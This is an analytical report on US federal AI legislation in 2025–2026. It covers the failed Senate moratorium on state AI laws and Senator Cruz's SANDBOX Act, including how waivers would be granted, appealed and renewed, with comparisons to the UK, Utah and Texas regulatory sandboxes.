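The real margin was probably narrow. Most of the 47 Democrats opposed the moratorium, so opponents needed about four Republicans. The Texas Tribune named Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as the most ardent critics. If Blackburn had kept to the deal, opponents would have needed at least one more Republican. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota and Rick Scott of Florida had raised concerns, but it's hard to know how either would have voted on the compromise.

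The House might still have been an obstacle. It had passed the bill by a single vote, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said she would oppose the bill if it came back with the moratorium. Van Beek expected party leaders to put enormous pressure on her if hers was the deciding vote.

### The two coalitions

Business groups and free-market conservatives made up most of the moratorium's public support. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* quotes supporters including the US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers, the Consumer Technology Association, Americans for Prosperity and the Club for Growth. The largest technology companies were less visible. A lobbyist told Obsolete that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had pushed hardest for the moratorium, and that bigger companies wanted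 it but worried about looking greedy. A lobbyist for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft did eventually press for it.

The opponents had much less in common. They included 40 attorneys general from both parties, more than 260 state lawmakers, the conservative House Freedom Caucus, labor unions, children's groups and several AI safety organizations. Some of the Republicans distrusted large technology companies, while others, such as Florida Governor Ron DeSantis, wanted to protect state laws. The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit in Texas, planned advertisements reminding conservatives that Cruz had once worried about AI "going rogue".

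### The arguments for a pause

Supporters of the moratorium mainly argued that companies could not reasonably follow a different set of AI rules in every state. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, counted 635 state AI bills in 2024, of which nearly 100 became law, and another 1,000 proposals in 2025. The American Innovators Network, which lobbies for startups, said complying with so many rules on a small budget kept new companies out of the market.

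Critics replied that the state laws differed but rarely contradicted each other. Obsolete asked supporters of the pause for a case in which one state required what another prohibited. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group, answered that state legislation used 57 definitions of AI, but gave no example of a direct conflict. Even without a conflict, a startup may have to pay a lawyer to review all the definitions. The Center for American Progress accepted that small companies' concerns might be valid, but thought large companies would gain at least as much from a pause.

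Cruz also argued that AI is an interstate business and therefore a matter for Congress. In a one-page summary that MLex's *US Senator Cruz issues latest text of budget bill* (2025) quotes, he objected to letting any one state "set AI rules for the entire country". Obsolete, one of his critics, partly supported this point by observing that companies usually follow the strictest rules that apply to them, which makes a patchwork of state laws easier to manage but also lets California set policy for everyone.

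But this argument works better for a national standard than for a pause. When Congress overrode state rules on food labels in 1990 and trucking in 1994, it put national rules in their place. Obsolete wrote that Congress had never really overridden state laws without replacing them. The Internet Tax Freedom Act is an exception, since it set no federal tax rules to replace the state taxes it barred, but it was far narrower than the moratorium.

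Supporters also said that a slow, fragmented system would help China. Doug Kelly, head of the American Edge Project, which Meta has funded heavily, told The Texas Tribune that state-by-state rules "will only slow us down". Critics answered that China regulates AI much more strictly than the United States and was catching up anyway. That weakens the claim that regulation decides which country leads in AI, but it doesn't show that 50 sets of rules would be harmless, since Chinese companies are mostly regulated by one national government.

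### The arguments against it

The most common objection was that Congress had nothing to replace the state laws with. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sympathized with the wish for simpler rules but called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". He warned that the country would lose state action without gaining a national policy. Even Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who became one of the moratorium's main advocates in the House, had said in February that "we can't preempt something with nothing".

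Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, answered that a pause would give Congress time to get regulation right. Blackburn was skeptical, because Congress had failed for years to pass online privacy and other technology bills. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047, had similarly noted in 2024 that companies warned of a patchwork of state laws when California passed its privacy law in 2018, and there was still no national privacy law. A pause might have made a federal AI law less likely, since companies free of state rules would have had less reason to bargain for one.

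State officials also saw the moratorium as an attack on their authority. The Center for American Progress thought it violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. That argument seems too broad, since Congress can regulate interstate commerce and often overrides state law in doing so. It is stronger for a state's internal affairs, such as how its own courts use AI.

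Cruz answered that, under the later drafts, states could decline the money. Gabe Weil, a law professor, pointed out that in many states the governor alone could accept it, and that this would bind the state for years after the governor left office.

Child safety probably divided Republicans more than any other issue. The attorneys general warned that states would lose laws against AI-generated explicit images, and Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, said her state would be unable to enforce its new protections against deepfake child pornography. Cruz's committee replied that laws on child safety and abuse material would survive if they were tech-neutral. That exception would have preserved older, general laws, but many of the newer ones dealt specifically with AI.

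### The state frontier-safety bills

Two state bills on frontier models were pending at the time. New York's RAISE Act would require developers of powerful models to test them for safety and assess their risks. It had passed the legislature in June with bipartisan support and was awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision. In California, Wiener was sponsoring SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047 that would protect whistleblowers at AI companies and plan a public computing cluster. About a week after the Senate vote, he expanded it to require the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

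TechNet, a trade group whose members included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had asked the White House earlier in 2025 for a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models, to last until national standards were in place. The congressional versions were much broader. None of their exemptions would have covered the RAISE Act, because it imposed duties specifically on AI developers.

The House text would have barred New York from enforcing the act for ten years, whatever Hochul decided. The compromise would have let the state keep the act if it gave up its share of the $500 million, a small sum for a state of its size. By the end, the pause threatened frontier-risk laws in New York and California much less than it had in May.

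The attempt may even have helped those bills. A consultant to groups opposing the moratorium told Obsolete that national Democrats found it harder to speak against any state AI law while Cruz was trying to block nearly all of them. In 2024, Nancy Pelosi and other prominent Democrats had opposed SB 1047 before Newsom vetoed it. Supporters of the RAISE Act had feared that New York's senators, Chuck Schumer and Kirsten Gillibrand, would press Hochul to veto the bill, but as of late June neither had taken a position.

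## What the September 2025 framework and the SANDBOX Act would do

On September 10, 2025, ten weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill, Cruz released a broader framework of five goals for AI legislation, which he called pillars. He also introduced the SANDBOX Act to carry out part of the first pillar. MeriTalk's *Sen. Cruz Unveils First AI Bill in 5-Pillar Framework* reported that he planned a series of bills, but so far he had text for only this one. Erwin's *Senator Cruz Leads on AI*, an approving commentary for the advocacy group Digital Liberty, described the other pillars as broad principles that Congress could later turn into a single AI package.

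### The five pillars

Cruz wanted Congress to write much of President Trump's AI policy into law. The White House's AI Action Plan, published on July 23, 2025, consisted mostly of tasks for federal agencies. At a subcommittee hearing on the day he released the framework, Cruz asked Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), whether the United States could beat China in AI without new legislation. Kratsios answered that the executive branch could do only so much on its own, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI’ve Got a Plan* (2026), the official record. He cited a precedent from Trump's first term, when Trump signed an executive order on AI in February 2019 and Congress put many of its activities into the National AI Initiative Act the following year.

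The table below pairs each pillar with the closest recommendation in the Action Plan, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces. The requests to Congress come from Kraus and from Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025).

| Pillar | What Cruz asked of Congress | Closest recommendation in the Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Unleash American innovation and long-term growth | Create a federal sandbox, speed up permits for AI infrastructure, and open federal datasets for training models | Sandboxes, faster permits for data centers and power, and better access to federal data |
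| Protect free speech in the age of AI | Stop government censorship, overhaul NIST's goals for AI, and counter foreign censorship of Americans | Remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's AI risk guide |
| Prevent a patchwork of burdensome AI regulation | Clarify federal standards to prevent burdensome state laws, and counter excessive foreign regulation | Take a state's AI rules into account when awarding some federal money |
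| Stop nefarious uses of AI against Americans | Act against impersonation scams, and extend the principles of the Take It Down Act to protect schoolchildren | Guidance on deepfakes in legal proceedings |
| Defend human value and dignity | Give bioethics more weight in federal policy, and oppose AI-driven eugenics | No close counterpart |

Most of these requests are too brief to judge. After his defeat in July, Cruz probably cared most about the third pillar, but Roll Call reported that he did not describe the federal standard that would override state laws. The Action Plan was milder toward state laws. It would have steered some federal money away from states with restrictive AI rules, while leaving states free to pass "prudent laws". Kratsios went further at the hearing and told Cruz that preemption was a way to solve the problem.

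The fourth pillar was the only one that consisted mainly of proposals for new protections. Kraus found it unclear what Cruz wanted to add for schoolchildren, because the Take It Down Act already covers sexually explicit deepfakes of them. Erwin worried that the heading could lead to more regulation than he would like, though he thought the items under it were narrow enough. Those items also have to fit with Cruz's promise, in the second pillar, to protect speech. At the hearing, Klobuchar described a deepfake of herself that had spread online that year and said platforms had handled it differently. She thought some fakes should come down and others, such as parody, should stay up with a label.

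Cruz later added detail to the fifth pillar in a bill with Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat. It would create a commission on human dignity within the legislative branch, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Warnock Introduce Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act*. The commission would hold hearings and advise Congress on the ethics of new technologies, especially bioethics, but it could not regulate anyone. None of the framework's five pillars dealt with catastrophic harm from frontier models.

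### Who would run the sandbox

Governments had already tried regulatory sandboxes, which suspend or change particular rules while companies test products under supervision. Britain started one for financial technology in 2016, and Utah opened one to all industries in 2021, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Kratsios gave an example from aviation. During Trump's first term, the government ran a pilot program for commercial drones, and he credited it with supplying the data for a new rule on flights beyond the operator's sight. (The Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA, had proposed that rule in August 2025 but had not yet adopted it.)

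The Action Plan recommended that regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission enable sandboxes whose participants would share their data and results openly. Cruz's bill would instead create a single program in the White House and let participants withhold trade secrets and other confidential business information from the public.

Cantwell asked Kratsios whether the plan meant an AI czar "waving a wand every day saying no and yes". Kratsios replied, "No, no, that sits with the agencies." Under Cruz's bill, the agencies would decide first, but Kratsios's office, OSTP, could overrule them. Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democrat whose state, Delaware, had launched an AI sandbox that summer, said at the hearing that she wasn't sure OSTP was the right place for a federal one.

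The government would need a new law for a program this broad. An agency usually has to publish a proposal and consider public comments before changing a regulation, and it can't drop a regulation that Congress requires. The SANDBOX Act would allow temporary exceptions in both cases.

### What a waiver could cover

The U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), numbered S. 2750 and referred to Cruz's committee, would add a new title to the 1976 law that established OSTP. AIP's page tracking the bill under its full name, *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act* (2025), lists no cosponsors and no action after the bill's introduction. Roll Call quoted praise for the bill from NetChoice, a technology trade group, and criticism from Public Citizen, a consumer group.

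Companies could ask the government to waive or modify a "covered provision". This can be almost any general rule that a federal agency has issued, along with related guidance, bulletins and answers to frequently asked questions. The bill takes the basic definition from the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets Congress overturn recent regulations. The definition excludes rules on matters such as an agency's own staff, but includes the rules of independent regulators, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. It has no cutoff date, so even a regulation from the 1970s would be eligible.

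The definition also includes rules that a statute expressly requires an agency to adopt, but not statutes themselves, so a waiver may achieve little when a statute imposes the same requirement. Kraus reports that when OSTP asked the public what was holding back AI, the US Chamber of Commerce wanted to relax the requirement that lenders explain why they reject credit applications, which is difficult when an AI model's decisions are hard to understand. The program could waive the regulation, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also entitles rejected applicants to a statement of reasons, so lenders would still have to give one.

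A request from the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, would fit the program better. The group wanted the Federal Reserve to clarify that 2011 guidance on how banks manage the risks of quantitative models does not cover generative AI. The program could waive guidance of that kind.

Companies that use AI could qualify, as well as those that develop it. The bill covers any product or service that contains or uses AI, even in part, and any "business model or production method" that does. For example, a bank that uses AI to screen loans or a factory that uses it to schedule machines could apply.

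The SANDBOX Act does not preempt state law, so a company with a federal waiver would still have to follow state rules for the same product unless the state chose to relax them. OSTP would have to share information with similar state programs, coordinate reviews with them, and accept joint applications from companies seeking relief from both federal and state rules.

### Applying for a waiver

OSTP would have a year after enactment to set up the program. It would first have to propose a process for reviewing applications, with detailed criteria for judging risk, and take public comments on it.

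An applicant would need to be subject to federal jurisdiction and have a business incorporated or mainly based in the United States, or plan to establish one within 180 days of signing a waiver agreement. A foreign company could therefore qualify through a new American subsidiary. The bill does not limit company size, so both startups and companies as large as Google could apply. Applicants would have to disclose criminal convictions, including those of senior managers, but a conviction would not automatically disqualify them.

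For each product, the company would identify the rules it wanted waived, explain why, and describe the expected benefits. These could be benefits to consumers, new jobs, wider economic opportunities, progress in AI or greater efficiency in the company's own business. The bill lists these as alternatives, so efficiency alone would be enough. The company would also have to describe the foreseeable risks, explain how it would reduce them, and argue that the benefits outweighed them.

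The bill tells applicants and agencies to consider three kinds of risk:

- **Health and safety:** a risk "likely to cause" bodily harm, death or a substantial adverse effect on someone's health, including that of an unborn child.
- **Economic damage:** likely "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets.
- **Unfair or deceptive trade practices:** conduct that the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits or that the commission's policy statements from the 1980s describe.

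These definitions are narrow. Economic damage would include a drone crashing through a customer's roof, but probably not an AI adviser losing a customer's savings in bad investments, because that loss isn't physical. The adviser's conduct might still count as an unfair or deceptive practice. The bill does not list discrimination or loss of privacy as separate risks. If "likely" is read literally, an agency might also have to disregard a small chance of a very large disaster, such as one involving a frontier model.

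The OSTP director could also apply for a waiver without a company's request, and would only need to believe that it would advance the development, deployment or use of AI in the United States. After approval, OSTP would publish the waiver in the Federal Register. Anyone could then apply to use it by meeting OSTP's requirements and signing an agreement, so a single application from the director could let a whole industry stop following a rule.

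### Deadlines, silence and appeals

OSTP would have 14 days to send a completed application to every agency responsible for one of the rules. Each agency would consult companies and technical experts, then decide whether the benefits outweighed the three kinds of risk. It would have 90 days and could request one 30-day extension. If several agencies were involved, each would decide only for its own rules, and the director would approve the parts they had agreed to.

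An agency would have to do more work to refuse a waiver than to approve one. To refuse, it would have to explain how the waiver could cause one of the listed harms, how likely that harm was, and why neither a partial approval nor changes to the plan would solve the problem. If the agency would accept a safer version, it would have to recommend changes. The applicant would then have 60 days to revise the application, and the agency would have up to 60 more to review it.

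If an agency missed its deadline, the director would have to presume that it did not object, and "may proceed with the application". Approval would not be automatic. The bill sets no deadline for the director's decision in this situation, and it doesn't clearly assign anyone to finish the agency's risk assessment. The written agreement for each waiver must include terms to reduce the risks described in the agency's record of its decision. If the agency never submitted a record, the bill would not require these terms, although the director could presumably still ask for them.

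A company could appeal an agency's refusal to the director by answering the agency's objections and explaining how it would reduce the risks. Within 60 days, the director would decide whether the appeal "sufficiently addresses the concerns" and approve or deny the application, without having to consult the agency again. If an agency refused one of the director's own applications, the director would write a statement answering the agency's objections, and OSTP would then, as Kraus points out, decide whether to approve its own appeal.

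### What would happen during a waiver

A waiver would take effect only after the applicant signed a written agreement with the director and the head of the agency. The director would have to provide the agreement within 45 days of approval. An agency head who had lost on appeal would still have to sign, and the bill has no rule for what happens if that official refuses.

While the company kept to the agreement, the government could not seek civil penalties or bring criminal charges against it for breaking the waived rules. Cruz stressed that this was not a free pass, saying in his prepared remarks for the hearing (*Sen. Cruz*, Senate Commerce Committee) that people creating or using AI "still have to follow the same laws as everyone else". That is true of statutes and of every regulation outside the waiver, but not of the waived regulations, which the company's competitors would still have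 to follow.

Consumers would keep any existing right to sue for actual damages or for an equitable remedy, such as a court order to stop a practice. The clause does not mention punitive damages or the fixed sums that some statutes award. It also leaves unclear what would happen to lawsuits that depend on proof that a company broke a regulation, since a company with a waiver could argue that it had not broken one.

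Before offering a product to consumers, the company would have to post warnings on a public website. Where applicable, these would include a statement that the product was still in testing and might not work as intended, and a list of the risks in the agency's record. The company would also have to tell consumers where to complain and that it could still be liable for harm.

The company would have to report any incident that harmed a consumer's health or safety, caused economic damage or involved an unfair or deceptive practice. The report would be due within 72 hours of the incident, even if the company learned of it later. The company would also file regular reports early in each waiver, around its midpoint and shortly before it expired. These would cover the number of customers, any unexpected risks, and what the company had done to repair any harm.

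The director could revoke a waiver if the company violated the agreement and failed to correct the violation within 30 days, or longer if the director allowed it. The bill gives no other ground for revocation, so if a product proved more dangerous than expected while the company was following its agreement, neither the director nor the agency could end the waiver early under this clause. The agency could still use any other law or regulation that applied. It could also reduce this risk by putting a safety threshold in the agreement.

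Each waiver would last two years, and the company could request up to four two-year renewals. The director would have to grant a renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had violated the agreement and could not correct the problem. The agency that approved the original waiver would have no formal role in this decision. The program would end 12 years after OSTP established it. The bill has no rule for waivers still in force on that date. They would probably end with the program, in which case only waivers that started in its first two years could last the full ten years.

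### One waiver from application to expiry

According to Kraus, the think tank Foundation for American Innovation told OSTP that many transport rules assume a human is operating the vehicle. One such rule, section 107.31 of the FAA's regulations, requires that the pilot or an observer be able to see a small commercial drone throughout its flight. Suppose Congress had passed the SANDBOX Act and OSTP had opened the program on January 1, 2027. A company that inspects roofs for homeowners wants to use AI-steered drones with nobody on site to watch them. It asks for a waiver of section 107.31, and OSTP receives its complete application on March 1, 2027.

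OSTP would have to send the application to the FAA by March 15. The FAA would have until June 13 to decide, or July 13 with an extension. The table assumes that the FAA gets the extension and that everyone uses all the time allowed. It also assumes that the company appeals on the day of a refusal and that all parties sign the agreement on the day it is due.

| What the FAA does | Last day for the decision | When the waiver starts | Last possible day of the waiver |
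|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | July 13, 2027 | August 27, 2027 | August 26, 2037 |
| Does not answer | None, but the director can approve from July 14, 2027 | August 28, 2027, if the director approves on July 14 | August 27, 2037 |
| Refuses, and the director reverses the refusal on appeal | September 11, 2027 | October 26, 2027 | October 25, 2037 |

The last column includes all four renewals. Without any, the waiver in the first row would end on August 26, 2029. The bill sets no deadline for filing an appeal, so the dates in the last row would be later if the company waited to file. They would also change if the FAA recommended changes to the application on July 13 instead of refusing it. The company could then take until September 11 to revise the application, and the FAA could take until November 10 to decide again.

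The FAA can already waive section 107.31 for this kind of flight. The bill would add a firm deadline for the FAA's decision, a presumption in the roof inspection company's favor if the FAA missed that deadline, and an appeal to the White House. The company would still need to follow the FAA's other drone rules and any applicable state privacy or trespass laws.

The company would have 72 hours to tell OSTP and the FAA if one of its drones injured a homeowner who had hired the company. If the drone injured a neighbor, the bill might not require a report, because the clause covers harm to "a consumer". The FAA's rule on reporting serious drone accidents would still apply, unless the company had obtained a waiver of that rule too.

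### Challenging a decision in court

People can usually challenge a federal agency's decision in court only once it is final. The SANDBOX Act would treat four things as final: an agency's record of its decision, the renewal of a waiver, the revocation of a waiver, and the director's failure to provide a written agreement.

The list omits the director's ruling on an appeal and approval after an agency's silence, the two ways a company could get a waiver that the responsible agency had never approved. It includes the granting of a renewal but not a refusal to renew.

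A court might still review these decisions. Courts generally treat a decision as final if it completes the agency's process and has legal consequences, and the director's ruling on an appeal would seem to do both. The director would also have to file "a record of the agency decision" after an appeal. This resembles the first item on the list, but that item refers only to records that agencies submit during their own review. A company defending its waiver could argue that Congress deliberately left the director's rulings off the list. That argument is probably weaker, since nothing in the clause makes the list exclusive, but opponents of a waiver might have to answer it before a judge considered whether the product was safe.

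### Making the changes permanent

In an op-ed excerpted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, Cruz also wrote that reports on the most frequently waived rules would help lawmakers decide whether to make the regulatory changes permanent. Section 703 of the bill sets up a procedure for this.

Each year, by the first day after May 1 on which both chambers were in session, the OSTP director would send Congress a "special message" recommending rules to amend or repeal. The main reason for a recommendation would be that companies had operated safely without the rule. But the message would also list rules for which agencies had refused waivers and any that the director wanted repealed "for any reason". A resolution could cover any rule in the message, so Congress could use the procedure to repeal a rule even if no company had ever tested a product without it.

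This part of the bill has a drafting error. It describes the sandbox program as the one "established under section 5107(b)", but the bill has no such section and creates the program in section 702(a). The reference is probably left over from an earlier draft. A court would likely treat it as a mistake, though Congress would normally correct it before passing the bill.

After the message arrived, any member of Congress could introduce a joint resolution to repeal or amend some or all of the listed rules. Both chambers would have to pass it within 60 legislative days, and the president would have to sign it unless Congress overrode a veto. Erwin calls this "a sort of reverse CRA process", after the Congressional Review Act. Under that law, Congress can only reject a recent rule as a whole, and the agency then can't issue a substantially similar one without new authority. Under section 703,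 as Kraus notes, Congress could also repeal old rules or change part of a rule. The agency could later propose the same rule again.

The procedure would take away a committee chair's usual power to block a measure by not acting on it. If a committee did not report the resolution within ten legislative days, the full chamber could take it up anyway. This would probably help Cruz more than it would hurt him, because resolutions on bank or drug rules would normally go to other committees, whose chairs could not block them.

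In the House, members would debate the resolution for no more than two hours and then vote. In the Senate, a simple majority could bring up the resolution, because senators could not debate the motion to do so. But S. 2750, as Cruz introduced it, does not limit Senate debate on the resolution itself, so a minority of senators could probably block a final vote unless supporters of a repeal had 60 votes to end debate. The Congressional Review Act prevents this by limiting debate to ten hours. Kraus, however, describes the process under S. 2750 as free of filibusters and requiring only majority votes.

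## The arguments for and against federal waivers for AI firms

The Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS* ("what they are saying") collects 22 endorsements of Cruz's framework and the SANDBOX Act, mostly from technology companies, trade groups and free-market organizations. Meta liked the program's broad scope. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, welcomed regulatory flexibility, and the Abundance Institute said the bill "flips the burden onto regulators". Others were more guarded. Microsoft said it looked forward to working with the committee on the bill, and the US Chamber of Commerce praised sandboxes in general but gave most of its statement to a national AI framework.

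The SANDBOX Act leaves state law alone, but both supporters and opponents sometimes described it as if it did not. Alliance for the Future, which supported the bill, said it would help avoid a patchwork of state laws. The AI Now Institute objected in *Reject Federal Sandbox and Civil Immunity Bills* that it would block states from passing and enforcing their own AI laws.

### The case for waivers

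Supporters of waivers point to the age of federal rules. The R Street Institute cites a 2017 Deloitte survey that found agencies had never updated 68 percent of federal regulations and had updated another 17 percent only once. But an old rule isn't necessarily a bad one, and the survey doesn't show how many of these rules hold back AI.

The Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development* gives the example of AI medical devices. A company may need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for minor changes to such a device, even though it could improve each time it processes more patients' data. Under the Act, the FDA could write a temporary rule for one product, which the foundation thinks is politically easier than changing the rules for a whole industry. But the FDA could not waive some of the approval requirements,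 because they are set by statute, and since 2022 it has been able to approve a company's plan for future changes along with the device itself.

The R Street Institute also sees waivers as policy experiments, in which companies would try a product without a rule and Congress would learn whether the rule was worth keeping. The bill would produce some useful data, since OSTP would have to tell Congress each year how many consumers the waivers affected and what harm they did. But the companies would supply much of that information themselves, and the bill does not require anyone to audit it or compare the results with those of similar products that still followed the rule.

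The reporting requirements also favor changing or removing rules. In its annual message to Congress, OSTP must explain why each rule that it waived, or that an agency refused to waive, "should be amended or repealed". Read literally, the text leaves no room for a finding that a rule worked well and should stay. Kraus thinks self-driving cars arguably need new standards to replace the old ones. The bill would let Congress write them, but he is concerned that it does nothing to favor adapting a rule over removing it.

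Supporters have a stronger case when they say that companies would remain liable for harm. The law firm Steptoe concluded that consumers could still bring private claims over conduct covered by a waiver, and that states could probably still enforce their own laws. Steptoe also found that the bill bars federal penalties "during the period" of a waiver, which leaves open whether an agency could punish the same conduct after the waiver expires, and that the bill may not protect a company's employees or suppliers.

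Liability is a weaker safeguard where only an agency can enforce a federal rule. Consumers have no right to sue under federal law over violations of many safety rules and would have to rely on state law.

### The case against them

Consumer groups objected most to OSTP's power to overrule other agencies. Public Citizen's *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block* called this power unprecedented. The Tech Oversight Project's *Ted Cruz AI Moratorium Reboot, Whistleblowers Testify About Meta Cover-Up* warned that OSTP could overrule the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces children's privacy rules.

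The bill's wording supports that warning. It covers independent agencies such as the FTC, and waivers could especially weaken the children's privacy law, which prohibits data collection that violates the FTC's regulations. If OSTP waived those regulations for a company, little of the law would still apply to that company.

Supporters can reasonably reply that agencies get blamed for accidents they permit but rarely for useful products they delay, so applicants need another office to turn to. But OSTP is an odd choice because it is a small policy office and all four of the program's stated purposes are to promote AI or the jobs and opportunities it creates.

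The Tech Oversight Project also predicted favoritism, with one set of rules for technology executives close to Trump and another for start-ups. Nothing in the bill requires OSTP to treat similar companies alike, and Steptoe expects companies with waivers to have clear advantages over competitors doing much the same thing. The bill provides some protection by requiring OSTP to name every company with a waiver in its annual report and give Congress all the related documents. Competitors that lose out could also sue, although the bill leaves some doubt about whether they could challenge the director's rulings on appeal. Congress could reduce the problem further by opening every waiver to any qualified company, as the bill already does for waivers that the director requests.

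Some of the criticisms overstate what the bill would do. If an agency missed its deadline, the director would presume that the agency had no objection and would then decide whether to grant the waiver. Both groups said the waiver would be automatic. The difference might not matter much for an applicant that OSTP already favored. A waiver could suspend regulations issued under a statute but not the statute itself, so the Tech Oversight Project also went too far when it said the White House could waive any law it found inhibiting and could block the Kids Online Safety Act before it took effect.

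The criticism of renewals is mostly fair, since the director would have to renew a waiver unless one of two exceptions applied. One exception applies if relevant information has "materially changed", which would probably include new evidence of danger, but the director alone would judge whether it had. The renewal rule would give companies some certainty, which matters if they have to build a factory or run a long trial.

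In December 2025, the Coalition for Sensible Safeguards (2025), an alliance of more than 220 labor, consumer, environmental and other groups, asked congressional leaders to reject the bill. It complained that companies would drive the assessment of their own risks. This is partly right. The company would write the first assessment, but the agency would also have to list the risks it foresaw. The coalition correctly noted that agencies would have to consult companies and technical experts but not the people a product might harm. The public could comment on OSTP's general criteria for judging risk, but the bill does not guarantee a comment period for individual applications.

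### Evidence from Britain

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs the most closely studied sandbox. Firms test their products under its supervision, and because it also regulates financial firms outside the sandbox, it knows the rules they want relaxed. According to the FCA (2026), it received 578 applications between 2016 and the end of 2022 and accepted 168, or 29 percent. Applications rose to 142 in the year to March 2026. The FCA had accepted 14 of these, though some decisions may still be pending.

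Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, used differences in when firms joined to estimate the sandbox's effect. After joining, firms raised 15 percent more capital and were 50 percent more likely to raise any. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

The working-paper version, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), found that smaller and younger firms gained most, and that the sandbox drew in more foreign and first-time investors, who would know least about a firm. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, perhaps because they needed the regulator's advice less. These results suggest that guidance and credibility accounted for much of the gain. OSTP could help companies with their applications, but the bill doesn't provide a case officer to guide them through the rules.

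A second study, Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan's *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (2022), found less benefit for participants. It paired each sandbox firm with a start-up founded in the same year and industry. The sandbox firms did better than the start-ups they were paired with, but they did not do significantly better after joining than before. This suggests that the program attracted or selected stronger firms. The samples were small, with 46 pairs for company accounts and 38 for fundraising, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. It found stronger evidence that other start-ups benefited. After a firm joined the sandbox, more start-ups entered its industry, and they raised more money.

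Both studies measured business success, which matters for Cruz's argument about innovation, but they provide little evidence about whether customers were harmed or whether Britain ended up with better rules.

### Evidence from Utah and Texas

Utah's program is the closest American precedent. State lawmakers created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it relax state rules for individual AI products. Deseret News (2026) reports that the office's early agreements covered ElizaChat, a mental health service, and Dentacor, a mobile dental provider. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists five later clinical pilots. Three renew existing prescriptions, one treats mild acne, and one provides physical therapy exercises.

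The office grants a company independence in stages. Doctronic, one of the prescription services, began with a physician approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. Each group of drugs can move to lighter review only after 250 prescriptions and with the office's approval. The service cannot renew controlled substances, change a dose or start a new drug, and it must report to the office every month.

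In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, but the state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explained that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. Utah's law requires the consent of the regulating agency, but that agency was the state's licensing division, so the doctors on the board could not veto the pilot.

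In early results, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and the AI generally erred on the side of caution, according to slides from the State of Utah. These results are useful evidence about the AI's recommendations, but they can't show how patients would fare once physicians stopped checking each recommendation first. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in October that three new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review.

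Texas has produced no comparable evidence. Its law took effect in January 2026 and lets companies test AI systems for 36 months, a period the state can extend for good cause. During the test, the state cannot punish them for violating the laws it has waived, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). The Texas Department of Information Resources must consult a new AI council about the program. In August 2026, the state had not yet appointed the council's members, according to GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies*. The six agencies in that headline are in a separate sandbox for the government's own AI systems.

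| | Utah | Texas | SANDBOX Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The AI office and the regulating agency, which must both sign | The Department of Information Resources | The regulating agency, but OSTP can overrule it |
| Length of a waiver | Up to 3 years | 3 years, or longer if the department extends it for good cause | Up to 10 years |
| Regular reports | Monthly | Quarterly | Three in the first two years, then at least one per renewal |

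Besides its size, Cruz's program would differ from Utah's in how waivers end and how applications are reviewed. Utah can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, while OSTP could revoke a waiver only if the company broke its agreement. Utah's outside clinicians usually put an application through several rounds of revision. A federal agency would have 90 days to review an application, or 120 with an extension, and might receive many at once.

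A federal agency could still copy Utah's method by writing stages and numerical targets into a waiver agreement. The bill allows this but doesn't require it, and a company that found the terms too strict could appeal to OSTP.

### What a waiver could mean for frontier models

In September 2025, the program would have had very little to waive in this area. No federal rule required developers to test frontier models for catastrophic risks before release. Biden's order had required some of them to report their safety tests, but Trump had revoked it, and the Commerce Department never finished a regulation on such reports. In January 2025, the department restricted exports of the most advanced models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but in May it announced that it would rescind that rule and not enforce it.

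Export controls on AI chips remained. Steptoe thought the Act could potentially allow waivers of export controls on AI hardware, software and services.

The Alliance for Secure AI criticized the bill for removing oversight at "the wrong time", according to *Ted Cruz AI bill could let firms bribe Trump*. There was hardly any federal oversight of frontier models to remove, so the bill posed a greater danger to rules that Congress might require later.

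If an agency issued those rules, the program could waive them as "covered provisions", even if a statute had required the agency to write them. The bill's definition, borrowed from the Congressional Review Act, excludes rules of "particular applicability", according to the text published by GovInfo, so it would probably not cover an order to a single company. It also excludes executive orders, according to the Pacific Legal Foundation's *What is the Congressional Review Act?*. OSTP's ability to waive a future requirement to test models before release would therefore depend on how the government imposed it.

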